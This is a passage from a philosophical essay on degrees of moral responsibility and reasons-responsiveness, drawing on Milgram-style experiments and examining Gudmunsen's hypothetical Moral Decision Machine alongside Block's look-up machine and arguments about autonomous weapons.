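Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory to cover such differences. Suppose Marcia promises to meet you at the airport but doesn't come because she has been depressed and can hardly get off the couch. On another trip, Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television and he doesn't feel like leaving. Both knew they ought to go. Both also pass the test of moderate responsiveness, because they would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, but Thomas seems more to blame.

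Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how much would have to change for the same kind of deliberation to lead Thomas or Marcia to act on a sufficient reason. Philosophers call two situations close if they differ only in a few minor ways. Thomas would have gone if the film had been duller or he had felt slightly less lazy, so the nearest situation in which he responds is close to the actual one. In a wide range of situations, Marcia's depression would have kept her from wanting to do anything, and it might have taken the fire or the million dollars to move her, so the nearest situation in which she responds is remote. On their view, this remoteness is what we mean when we say it was harder for her to keep her promise, and it is why she is less responsible for breaking it.

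Receptivity comes in degrees too. Coates and Swenson say that a person can be more receptive by recognising a wider range of reasons or by recognising them in a more intelligible pattern. In a hypothetical case, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they are equally reactive. But most fourteen-year-olds recognise fewer moral reasons than adults do and apply them less consistently, so Alexandra is probably less receptive than Davis in both ways, and therefore less responsible.

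This seems to excuse bigots too easily, since a racist may fail to see reasons that are obvious to everyone else. Coates and Swenson reply that someone who has made himself less receptive to reasons, by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts, is still responsible for what follows. If he is less receptive for some other reason, they accept that he may be somewhat less to blame. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was less responsible for his attitudes than a racist today, though still blameworthy.

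Their measure of reactivity gives the right answer about Marcia and Thomas, but it works less well for people who badly want to do wrong. Suppose a collector steals a painting he has coveted for thirty years, and a bored teenager steals a similar one on a whim. Rain would have been enough to stop the teenager, but only an armed guard would have stopped the collector. If only distance matters, the collector is less responsible than the teenager just because he is more determined.

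Alex Kaiserman has suggested a repair. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest situation in which the person chooses to act differently, and d₂ the distance to the nearest one in which he makes that choice and acts on it. The degree to which he acts freely is then d₁ ÷ d₂. The collector would leave the painting if he ever chose to, so his two distances are equal, say 10, and his ratio is 1. Suppose Marcia would have chosen to go to the airport if she had slept slightly better, at a distance of 2, but would actually have gone only if there had been a fire, at a distance of 10. Her ratio is 0.2. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such distances, but the ratio has the advantage of not depending on how firmly someone wants to do wrong.

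Kaiserman himself doubts that we should measure distance at all. Suppose a guest has poisoned a cake and nearly warns you, but loses her nerve, and you eat a slice. You came much closer to refusing the cake because she nearly confessed, but that doesn't change how responsible you are for eating it. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts instead from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons in performing it. He interprets this causally, and borrows Sartorio's idea that the absence of a reason can be a cause. On his view, a person is responsible for an act to the extent that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, caused it. If an addict takes a drug partly because it will relieve his withdrawal symptoms, which is a reason, and partly because of a craving that bypasses his reasons, he is partly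 responsible. Likewise, a child who resists a marshmallow partly to get two later and partly because nothing happened to distract her deserves only part of the credit.

This account avoids comparing remote situations, but it needs a way to measure how much each cause contributed to a decision, which is hardly easier. Both accounts also measure only responsibility for a particular act. Marcia is less to blame than Thomas but equally a moral agent. To decide who counts as a moral agent, we need a standard for a person's overall responsiveness to reasons.

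### Typical humans as a standard

Gudmunsen suggests that an agent is responsive enough if it can respond to moral reasons about as well as typical humans do, judged by performance. He calls this the lowest uncontroversial bar and notes that some writers set it lower. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who argue that some social animals behave morally, do not require an animal to match a human. Floridi and Sanders set the bar lower still. On Gudmunsen's reading, they would count an agent that responded to only a few moral reasons, or even one. That seems too low, because a dog that would never bite a child might qualify even if nothing else about it suggested any grasp of morality. Gudmunsen's standard excludes the dog because it requires an agent to respond to a wide enough range of moral reasons.

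The human standard can look circular. The doctor is a moral agent because she responds adequately to moral reasons, and her responsiveness is adequate because it matches that of typical people, including her. On this reasoning, typical adults could never fail the test, however they behaved. Gudmunsen more or less accepts this. He compares adult humans to the International Prototype Kilogram, the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram. People devised the concept of moral agency to describe one another, so he thinks a theory on which most humans are not moral agents is no longer about that concept.

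The comparison is a good defence of using humans to judge other candidates, since a cylinder can be used to weigh potatoes even if it can't be used to check its own weight. But it doesn't give a sceptic a reason to think humans deserve the status. It also raises the problem of what happens when the standard changes. Over about a century, the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by some fifty micrograms, and by definition only the copies had gained or lost mass. Similarly, if a generation of propaganda made typical adults much worse at responding to the suffering of strangers, the human standard would fall with them, and a being that had been too insensitive to qualify would become a moral agent without changing.

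We could prevent this by tying the standard to typical humans as they are today, but people today may already respond poorly to reasons. "Typical" would also have to mean something like the lower end of the ordinary range, because a large share of adults fall below the average.

It is better to ask what the status of moral agent is for. We demand justifications from moral agents, argue with them about what they did and expect them to act differently when they see they were wrong. A moral agent needs to be responsive enough for this to have a point. This standard is vaguer than Gudmunsen's, but it does not mention typical humans, so whether they meet it is a factual question. Scientists made a similar change in 2019, when they stopped defining the kilogram by the cylinder and used a constant of nature instead.

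### How typical people behave

The best-known evidence that typical people do badly comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. For the first one he published, in 1963, he recruited 40 men from the New Haven area, supposedly for research on memory. An experimenter told each man to give another participant an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time from 15 up to 450 volts. The other participant, who worked for Milgram and received no real shocks, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon stopped answering. Whenever a man hesitated to give a shock, the experimenter used up to four set phrases to tell him to go on. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 went to 450. When Milgram described the procedure to students beforehand, they predicted that hardly anyone would go that far.

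Obedience depended heavily on the setup. In later versions, about 40 per cent of participants went to the end when the victim was in the same room, and only about a fifth did when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

Researchers who repeated the study have stopped it earlier for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, by which point the victim had demanded to be let out, and 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue. In the comparable version of Milgram's study, 82.5 per cent continued. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a shorter scale in Poland, and 72 of their 80 participants pressed the last button. The willingness to obey seems real and not peculiar to the 1960s, but Milgram's most famous percentage may exaggerate it. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) went through his archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real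 were more likely to stop.

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in another building, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. A researcher told some of the students that they were late, some that they were just on time and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Students about to speak on the parable were not significantly more likely to help than the others.

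These groups were small, with only ten students in the late one. Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data were too weak to show that the parable made no difference. When Batson and colleagues ran a related study in 1978, being late mainly affected students who thought the researcher badly needed their help. This suggests that some of the seminarians were torn between two obligations, since somebody was waiting for them too. Darley and Batson also thought some hurried students had not fully taken in that the man was in trouble, which would be a failure of receptivity.

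Other findings of this kind have held up less well. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a payphone helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with only one of 25 who had not found a dime. Later researchers failed to get the same result.

Psychologists have also tested how steady people's judgements are by asking them the same question twice. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate, on a seven-point scale, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then rate them again about a week later. On average, 49 per cent changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, switching from opposed to in favour or the reverse. The proportion who switched sides ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas.

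These changes are a concern because most of them don't seem to have come from people thinking about the dilemmas and finding better reasons. When 241 of the participants came back for a third session, the changes had tended not to last, and those who had changed their ratings once were more likely to change them again. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas about killing with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found similar stability in all three, so the dilemmas don't seem to be a special case.

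Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, show where such changes tend to occur. They asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people completed enough sessions to be included. The researchers scored each person's stability on a repeated choice as the proportion of times she gave her more usual answer, so the lowest possible score was 50 per cent.

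On the three choices the researchers expected to be easy, people agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time, and average stability was at least 99 per cent. On the three controversial choices, average stability was between 86 and 88 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six choices. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the years of life a patient would gain. On the controversial choices, people tended to be less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the instability.

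A person who changes her mind about two almost equally deserving patients may be responding to the reasons perfectly well, because the reasons barely favour either of them. Such reversals are therefore poor evidence that people often make serious errors. Agreement on the easy choices shows that people's judgement is steady where the reasons seem clear to them, though it doesn't prove that they were right. People may also be able to correct some of their inconsistency. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that in experiments, repeatedly evaluating pairs of morally equivalent cases made people's judgements less inconsistent.

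### From situations to weak responsiveness

Some philosophers conclude from experiments like Milgram's that most of us respond only weakly to moral reasons. They argue that if people responded well to moral reasons, their conduct would change when the reasons changed and otherwise stay much the same. Being a few minutes late is a poor reason to leave a man groaning in a doorway, but it seems to have had a large effect on whether the seminarians helped. On this view, their circumstances governed what they did more than moral reasons did. Nothing suggests that the seminarians were worse than other people, so these philosophers take the same to be true of most of us.

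This moves too quickly from groups to individuals. Darley and Batson watched each student once. If 63 per cent of unhurried students and 10 per cent of late ones help, lateness determines whether about half of them help in that situation. We cannot infer that any particular student is bad at responding to moral reasons in general, any more than we can judge how honest the doctor is from one lie. Milgram's participants also showed that they recognised the reason to stop. Many sweated, stammered and argued with the experimenter, but they had trouble acting on the reason while someone in authority was telling them to ignore it.

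Manuel Vargas replies to the conclusion that people are rarely responsible by denying that they have one fixed capacity to respond to reasons. He thinks that we have many narrower abilities, and that our circumstances partly determine which of them we have at a given moment. A man may be able to respond to a stranger's pain on an ordinary afternoon but be less able to when an experimenter is standing beside him. On this view, the experiments show that responsibility is patchier than we assumed, and they give us a reason to design institutions in which people can respond well. Vargas's view makes it harder to say what remains constant in a moral agent, but we could say that she has enough of these abilities across ordinary situations.

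Michael McKenna and Brandon Warmke (2017) call their reply pessimistic realism. They accept that the findings should lower our opinion of how well people respond to reasons, but deny that this threatens free will and responsibility in general. Someone too easily swayed by their surroundings can still have the capacity to respond to reasons, and McKenna and Warmke end by considering how people might strengthen it. This seems the right response to Milgram's results, because a capacity that often fails under pressure is weak in those conditions rather than absent.

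On Coates and Swenson's view, some of the evidence counts against excusing people. If a man would have stopped giving shocks had the experimenter been on the telephone, then a situation in which he responds to the victim's suffering is quite close to the actual one, so he is highly responsible for continuing. The more trivial an influence is, the worse an excuse it makes. Heering would object that a trivial detail can sometimes take away a person's ability altogether, as the tilt of a spouse's smile did for Razvan. We cannot tell from the experiments which participants were like Razvan and which simply gave in.

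Even so, typical people meet a standard based on what moral agency is for. The men in Milgram's laboratory understood the victim's protests, and someone could have argued with them afterwards about what they had done. The experiments are more of a problem for Gudmunsen's standard, because they show that how well people respond to reasons depends on the situation. People are almost perfectly consistent about easy choices between kidney patients, but most of them give in to an insistent experimenter. Anyone who claims that a being responds as well as a typical human therefore has to specify the conditions.

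### Why a success rate is not enough

We might try to avoid this difficulty by counting how often an agent gets things right across many varied cases. Suppose two emergency department nurses, Ruth and Carol, decide which patients a doctor must see at once. Each faces 100 grave cases in a year and chooses rightly in 98. Neither misreads any symptoms, so their errors are moral ones.

Ruth once moves a friend's child ahead of a sicker patient, and once leaves a man waiting because he has been rude to her. Carol also fails twice, with the only two homeless patients she sees. She can see how ill they are, but she thinks they are wasting the hospital's time, so she makes them wait behind people with sprained ankles. Ruth also sees two homeless patients, and she sends both straight to a doctor.

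| Right choices | Ruth | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Homeless patients | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Other patients | 96 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
| Forecast for a hospital where half the patients are homeless | About 98 of 100 | About 50 of 100 |

The forecast depends on the assumption that Ruth will keep making occasional errors unrelated to who the patient is, and that Carol will always fail homeless patients and never fail anyone else. Carol's overall error rate then equals the proportion of her patients who are homeless, which was 2 per cent last year and would be 50 per cent in the other hospital, although she would not have changed. An overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the agent.

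Two failures are not much evidence of a pattern. If two errors fell at random among 100 cases, the chance that they would land on exactly the two homeless patients is 1 in 4,950. That low probability is weak evidence against coincidence unless we had a reason to single out homeless patients before we looked, because any two errors have something in common, such as happening on a Tuesday. We have a reason in Carol's case, because we know why she made them wait. If we didn't, it would be sensible to watch what she did with the next few homeless patients.

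Error rates are even less informative when errors differ in severity. Imagine a third nurse, Joan, who also made two scattered errors. Ruth's two patients each spent a night in avoidable pain, and Joan's two patients died. If we counted a death as a hundred times worse than a night of pain, Joan would have done a hundred times as much harm at the same rate of error. The hospital should care a great deal about this difference, but it may be only luck, as was the amount of harm the doctor's overdose caused.

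Severity does bear on responsiveness if the nurses knew what was at stake. Suppose Joan realised that her patients might die, while Ruth knew that hers were only in pain. Joan then ignored much stronger reasons than Ruth did. If Joan reliably acted to spare patients pain but was often unmoved when they might die, she would be like a shoplifter who is deterred by a £50 fine but not by a £500 one. She would then be less receptive to reasons than Ruth, even though their rates are identical.

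All three nurses are still moral agents. Carol resembles the planter who would spare his daughter pain, since she treats suffering as a reason but discounts some people's. But if she had got her 98 cases right only because a supervisor was watching, or by copying the nurse beside her, she could have the same score without being responsive to reasons herself. Whether an agent's responsiveness is adequate depends on which types of reason the agent can respond to, whether its failures cluster, and how it comes to be right, none of which can be determined from a 98 per cent success rate alone.

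### Responsiveness over time

Nicole Vincent argues that Fischer and Ravizza's test for responsiveness, which looks at other possible situations, cannot justify blame or retributive punishment. She would keep the rest of their theory but look at how the mechanism that produces a person's actions behaves in the actual world over a span of time, and in particular whether it responds to reasons often enough. She does not insist on a specific length of time.

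Her proposal deals well with Fred, the agoraphobic who would leave his house only in a fire. We look at his last ten years rather than at the imagined fire, and in those years he has had many good reasons to go out and has never acted on one. So, as Mele thought, he is not to blame for breaking his promise. The doctor's twenty years of honesty also count directly in favour of her being responsible for the lie, provided the same mechanism operated throughout.

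The proposal is harder to apply to someone who repeats a mistake. Suppose a senior nurse explains to Carol what was wrong with making the two homeless patients wait, and Carol then makes the next six wait too. Whether her mechanism responds to reasons sufficiently often depends on which occasions we count. If we count all her decisions, it still does, and she is to blame for all eight failures. If we count only her decisions about homeless patients, she has responded on none of eight occasions, and each new failure makes her look less responsible. Most people would say instead that she is more to blame for the later failures, because the nurse had already explained the mistake to her.

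We could avoid this result by always counting widely, but then the test becomes an overall success rate and hides Carol's pattern. A narrow count is more informative if we also consider what Carol does after people correct her. Suppose that after the senior nurse talks to her, she sends the next homeless patient straight to a doctor, but returns to her old habit with the one after that. Her one success shows that she could act on what the nurse had told her, so the relapse is hard to excuse. It is also better evidence than an imaginary fire or a million dollars, because it happened and because the patient's need moved her. If she instead sincerely tried to change for years and failed with every homeless patient, we would begin to have evidence that she could not.

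## A machine that copies human moral decisions

Gudmunsen imagines a machine that only copies people, as Carol might have copied the nurse beside her. He argues that this machine would respond adequately to moral reasons. It would sometimes do something terrible, but he replies that people do too.

### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen sets his example in the distant future. A team of computer scientists collects records of moral decisions that people have made over hundreds of years, until there is one for almost any situation. Each record, which he calls a snapshot, contains the physical facts surrounding a decision, including the person's role and relationships and many details that made no difference. It contains no moral principles. When the Moral Decision Machine faces a situation, it gathers the same kinds of facts from sensors, internet searches and its memory. It then finds a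 matching snapshot and does exactly what the person in it did.

Suppose a man is holding one hostage in a building with three entrances at two in the morning, and the media are taking an interest. The machine finds a snapshot of a human negotiator in a similar situation. The match need not be perfect. Gudmunsen compares moving from one situation to the other to travelling between close parallel worlds, where the people are different but have similar looks, abilities and histories.

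In the snapshot, the negotiator talked to the hostage-taker cautiously over a megaphone until he surrendered. The machine does the same, but this hostage-taker refuses to surrender. The situation no longer matches the snapshot, so the machine searches again. This time it finds a snapshot of an aggressive negotiator who immediately planned to storm the building, and it begins planning to do the same. Throughout, it would look like a human negotiator. It would even explain its actions and give other people instructions, because human negotiators do.

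Gudmunsen doesn't think the machine is a moral agent, because it relies on other people's judgement in a way he thinks may rule out responsibility. He claims only that it meets his other condition, adequate responsiveness to moral reasons.

### The argument from uncodifiable morality

Gudmunsen designed the example mainly as a reply to an argument about weapons that would choose their own targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to such weapons that would survive any improvement in the technology. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), puts their first argument in three steps:

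1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Morality is codifiable if someone with no moral education could act well in any situation by applying a set of universal rules. Many philosophers doubt that it is. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code was, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. For instance, "Tell grieving families the truth" is a good rule, but a widow may have begged the doctor not to tell her how her husband died.

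Purves and colleagues spend less time on the first premise. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus's view that a computer can only behave arbitrarily or follow strict rules. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they overlook machine learning, in which a machine infers principles from many sample cases instead of having programmers write them down.

Gudmunsen accepts the second premise for the sake of argument. His machine copies what people with moral judgement chose to do. It contains no moral rules and does not act at random. If this amounts to exercising moral judgement, the first premise is false. If it doesn't, a machine can respond to moral reasons without moral judgement, and the conclusion matters much less. He uses the same example against philosophers who think that responding to moral reasons requires emotions or an evolutionary history, since the machine has neither.

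One could object that the machine does follow a rule, which is to find the closest snapshot and do what that person did. Someone with no moral education could follow this rule too, given the database and enough time. But if following it led to acting well, the database would itself be a code, and the second premise would be false. The argument therefore fails whether or not the machine follows a rule. Its defenders would do better to deny that the machine could work, and they are most open to challenge on the matching of situations.

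No two situations are exactly the same, so the machine has to ignore some differences. Gudmunsen suggests that the designers could calibrate a margin of error, wide enough to keep the database manageable but narrow enough that most people agree it leaves out no morally relevant difference. He says a driver on the phone may sometimes count as the same as any other distracted driver. But suppose the driver is on the phone to a hospital because her passenger has stopped breathing. The designers would have to foresee that this matters. Working out which facts matter is a large part of moral judgement. If the designers can write a general rule for doing this, they have codified much of morality after all, and if they can't, they have to judge each type of case themselves.

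They might have to consider a great many types, since twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and thirty in about a billion. Gudmunsen replies that relatively few facts usually matter, because most people think killing is wrong in almost all circumstances. This reply is more reassuring about easy cases than about hard ones, such as negotiating with a man who has a gun to someone's head.

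He also points to image recognition and large language models as systems that already search large databases quickly. But these systems normally produce answers using a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than by searching stored examples for a match. They are better evidence for the point about machine learning than for the claim that a machine could practically look up what somebody once did.

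Still, Gudmunsen only needs the machine to do as well as people, who also overlook facts that matter. So suppose the designers could build it.

### Whether the machine may err as people do

The person in a snapshot may have made a serious mistake, and the machine would repeat it. Gudmunsen's reply to this objection has the following steps:

1. Occasional incompetence does not prevent a human from responding adequately to moral reasons.
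2. The average human responds adequately to moral reasons, by definition.
3. The machine responds to moral reasons as well as the average human does, because it does what humans did in relevantly identical situations.
4. So the machine responds adequately to moral reasons, even though it is occasionally incompetent.

We can accept the second premise, Gudmunsen's human standard, here despite its problems. The first premise is true, but what makes it true of people may not apply to the machine. The doctor who lied kept her standing as a moral agent because she had the capacity to respond to what the family was owed and failed to use it. When the machine copies a lie, it hasn't failed to use any capacity, because it finds a matching snapshot and repeats what the person did, just as it does when it copies an honest doctor. A copied lie is therefore not a lapse of the machine's own, though it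 can have those too, such as misreading a sensor or acting too late.

Gudmunsen could answer that only performance matters and that the machine performs as well as a person. This answer depends entirely on the third premise, which does not follow from the fact that humans chose each of the machine's acts.

One reason is that acts copied from several competent people may not be competent conduct when combined. Suppose the cautious negotiator promised that nobody would enter the building during the talks. The aggressive negotiator made no such promise, and storming the building was defensible in his situation. The machine would make the first negotiator's promise and then storm the building as the second did. It would break a promise, although neither negotiator did. The designers could prevent this by counting the promise as a relevant fact, so that the machine has to copy someone who had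 made the same promise. But the more of its own past conduct the machine has to match, the fewer snapshots will fit.

Gudmunsen discusses a milder version of this problem. He admits that the machine might be cautious one minute and aggressive the next, while people tend to keep giving weight to the same reasons. He thinks this would make it seem erratic but not morally incompetent, because most negotiators would respond to similar situations in roughly similar ways. The experiments on choosing between kidney patients give his view some support, since people agreed almost unanimously about the easy choices. The problem would arise in cases where competent people disagree, and his own hostage case seems to be one.

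A second reason to doubt the third premise is that the people in the snapshots may not be typical. Suppose a hospital lets the machine decide what to tell families after fatal mistakes. Doctors who have never made such a mistake will have left no snapshots of what they would say. Imagine 1,000 doctors, of whom 900 are careful and 100 careless. Nine of the careful doctors and 30 of the careless ones make a fatal mistake, leaving 39 snapshots. If one in nine careful doctors lies to the family, and half of the careless ones do, 16 of the 39 snapshots show a lie, or 41 per cent. But if all 1,000 doctors had made a fatal mistake and lied at the same rates, 150 would have lied, or 15 per cent. A machine that chose among the matching snapshots at random would lie nearly three times as often as the average doctor would.

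The numbers are invented, and the bias could go the other way. If trained negotiators deal with most hostage-takers, the machine might do better than the average person. So a database of human decisions doesn't necessarily represent what the average person would do. In the doctor's case, twenty years of honesty would supply many good snapshots, but the closest match for a frightened doctor whose mistake has just killed a patient might be the night she lied.

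### How errors are linked and what follows them

Suppose the designers solve these problems, and a person and the machine each make a serious error in 2 per cent of their decisions. If the decisions are independent, each has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, chance of making at least one serious error in 50 decisions. Gudmunsen is therefore right that we can't dismiss the machine merely because it will eventually do something terrible, since most people who make enough decisions will too.

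But the machine's errors may not be independent. If the same situation comes up 50 times and the search returns the same snapshot each time, the machine will be right every time or wrong every time. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the snapshot is bad, there is a 2 per cent chance that the machine will get all 50 decisions wrong.

| Over 50 decisions | Independent errors | The same snapshot every time |
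|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | About 64 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 50 are wrong | Practically zero | 2 per cent |

The machine is much less likely than the person to make any mistake, but if it makes one, it makes fifty of them. If fifty hospitals each used a copy of the machine with the same database, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

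People's errors can also be linked, as Carol's were. We learned most about her from what she did after the senior nurse explained the mistake. As Gudmunsen describes it, the machine has no way to recognise a mistake or stop repeating it. If a family discovered that it had lied, it might match a doctor who had broken down and apologised in those circumstances, and its copied apology could look like recognition. But the snapshot of the lie would still be in the database, so the machine would lie again the next time a patient died in the same way.

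A defender could say that the machine's history is one of the facts it has to match. After its first lie, it would then look for a doctor who had already lied to one family, had been found out, and now had to face another. Many such doctors would tell the truth, so the machine would appear to have learned from its mistake. But its history would soon be unlike any human's, because it would combine the actions of hundreds of different people. A search that took all of this history into account would probably find no match, and one that ignored it would return to the original lie. The designers would have to choose which parts of the machine's past mattered, so they would again be supplying the judgement, as they would if they deleted the bad snapshots from the database.

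The same problem affects Gudmunsen's reply about historical change. He accepts that new technology, institutions or moral discoveries could make some snapshots outdated, so that the machine would miss some reasons. But he compares the machine to a human time-traveller, who would still respond adequately to moral reasons even if some of her views were old-fashioned. He thinks such responses would become inadequate only if the moral reasons people respond to had changed fundamentally, and that the reasons in everyday situations are unlikely to change much.

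This is plausible for most everyday decisions, but a database covering hundreds of years could include slaveholders. If a slaveholder travelled to the present, people could argue with him and might change his mind. The machine would keep copying him whenever his snapshot was the best match, unless someone changed its database.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a similar machine that holds conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because only a limited number of letters can be typed in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.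 The programmers might base the machine's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Two systems could respond in the same way to everything anyone might say to them, even though only one was intelligent. He argues only that certain processes are too simple to count as intelligent, not that an intelligent being must work as we do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films like us, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because they processed information differently. Someone could similarly deny that the Moral Decision Machine responds to moral reasons while accepting that another kind of machine might.

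Block illustrates the point with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first to move, makes the same move against the second, and uses the second's reply against the first. He is only passing the grandmasters' moves between them, though he seems to play brilliantly. Likewise, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. If the Moral Decision Machine handles a hostage-taker with tact, the tact seems to belong to the negotiator it is copying.

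Gudmunsen considers the objection that the machine isn't using its own judgement. He answers that a person who uses a calculator still acts for herself, and that people may also rely on tools to respond to moral reasons. He adds that the database is part of the machine. The machine would be helpless without it, but a person would be helpless without a working brain, and we do not conclude that people are unresponsive to reasons.

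The location of the database probably doesn't matter. Block's list is also inside his machine. He points out too that someone who understands only English could memorise a set of replies in Chinese. The replies would then be in that person's head, but any intelligence in them would still belong to whoever wrote them. A calculator is different because the person using it usually knows what she wants to calculate and why, and she can notice when an answer is absurd. Gudmunsen's machine has nothing comparable to check a snapshot against.

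One difference between the two machines helps Gudmunsen. Block's programmers have already written a reply to everything anyone could type, whereas the Moral Decision Machine has to find the snapshot that best fits a situation that is never quite the same. Gudmunsen says that it does a good deal of the framing and processing itself. If its matching could pick out the morally important features of a case unlike any in the database, it might have a real ability to recognise moral reasons. But its responsiveness would then come from that ability, and it would have much less need to copy anyone. As Gudmunsen describes it, the machine matches situations using a margin of error set by its designers, which makes it much closer to Block's machine.

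### Acting for a reason and acting in accordance with it

A person acts in accordance with a reason if she does what it favours, whatever her motive. She acts for the reason if that reason is why she does it.

Purves and colleagues base their second argument on this difference. They describe a soldier who obeys the rules of war but kills out of racial hatred. They think there is something wrong with his killing even when his targets are legitimate, and that deploying him would be objectionable. An autonomous weapon wouldn't hate anyone, but they argue that it couldn't act for the right reasons either, however well it chose its targets. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

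Critics think that the objection that such machines do not act for moral reasons is given too much weight. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe we should prefer the soldier merely because of his motives. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the objection is unsound. But even if we ought to use the more accurate machine, it does not follow that it acts for moral reasons, since we also use smoke alarms because they are reliable, and they do not act for moral reasons.

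Gudmunsen claims that his machine does act for the same reasons as the person in the snapshot, even though it may be unable to state or understand them. He relies on supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some matter of fact. If so, the moral reasons in a situation depend on its empirical facts, which the machine responds to. Since the present situation has the same relevant facts as the one in the snapshot, it contains the same reasons. Gudmunsen concludes that when the machine repeats the negotiator's act, it responds to the same reasons she did.

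If the situation the machine faces is a good match for the one in which a human made the original decision, supervenience implies that the same moral reasons are present in both, and that an act that was right in the first will be right in the second. This shows that the machine can act in accordance with moral reasons, but not that it acts for them. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, and the smoke gives people a reason to leave the building, but nobody thinks the alarm sounds for that reason.

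Gudmunsen can fairly reply that his machine is sensitive to far more than an alarm is. If the hostage weren't in danger, the machine would find a different snapshot and do something else. But its response to the danger depends entirely on what somebody once did. If the best match came from a negotiator who had taken a bribe to let a hostage die, the machine would let this hostage die too, even though she would be in the same danger and there would be the same reason to save her.

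Human responses also depend on influences that could have been different, such as upbringing and training. JoJo might have been kind if someone other than the dictator had raised him. But a negotiator who has learned why hostages matter can use that understanding to respond to a hostage unlike any she has dealt with before and to criticise her own training, whereas the machine has only the record of what she did.

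The snapshots cause a further problem because they record the facts surrounding a decision but not the motive behind it. Imagine two negotiators who each save a hostage in the same way, one because he cares about the hostage and the other because he wants a promotion. If their snapshots are otherwise the same, the machine will do the same thing whichever one it finds. On Gudmunsen's view, it would act for the hostage's sake if it copied the first negotiator and for a promotion if it copied the second. Yet nothing in the machine would be different, and it has no career. He could say that it acts for the hostage's sake in both cases, but then it doesn't always act for the reasons of the person it copies, and he needs another explanation of why it acts for moral reasons at all.

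In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) makes a related distinction between moral action and mere behaviour. She thinks an artificial system could in principle be a moral agent, but that existing ones lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. She argues that when people delegate a moral decision to such a system, they replace what should have been a moral action with mere behaviour, even if the result is reliably correct. Her distinction fits Gudmunsen's machine. The negotiator in the snapshot performed a moral action if she acted for the sake of the hostage in her own case, but she knew nothing about the hostage the machine is now trying to save.

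The machine also differs from a two-way radio because the negotiator doesn't know about this hostage. Block observes that a radio can give sensible answers because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas the people who wrote his machine's replies never hear them. If the police consulted the negotiator by radio, she could consider the danger to this hostage and decide what it gave them reason to do, but when the machine copies her, there may be nobody who has considered that danger.

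Gudmunsen could give up the claim that the machine acts for the same reasons and say that it responds to moral reasons simply because it does what those reasons favour about as often as people do. He would then have a good reply to anyone who rejects the machine only because it sometimes makes serious errors. But he would also have to count Carol as responsive to her patients' needs if she got her 98 cases right by copying the nurse beside her.

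## Whether relying on others' judgements leaves room for responsibility

Gudmunsen denies that his machine is a moral agent, although he thinks it responds to moral reasons well enough. His argument has the following steps:

1. On every moral question, the machine defers to the person in the snapshot.
2. An agent that always defers on moral questions is not autonomous, because its moral acts do not come from its own values and capacities.
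3. An agent that is not autonomous cannot be responsible for what it does.
4. A moral agent must be able to be responsible for what it does.
5. So the machine is not a moral agent.

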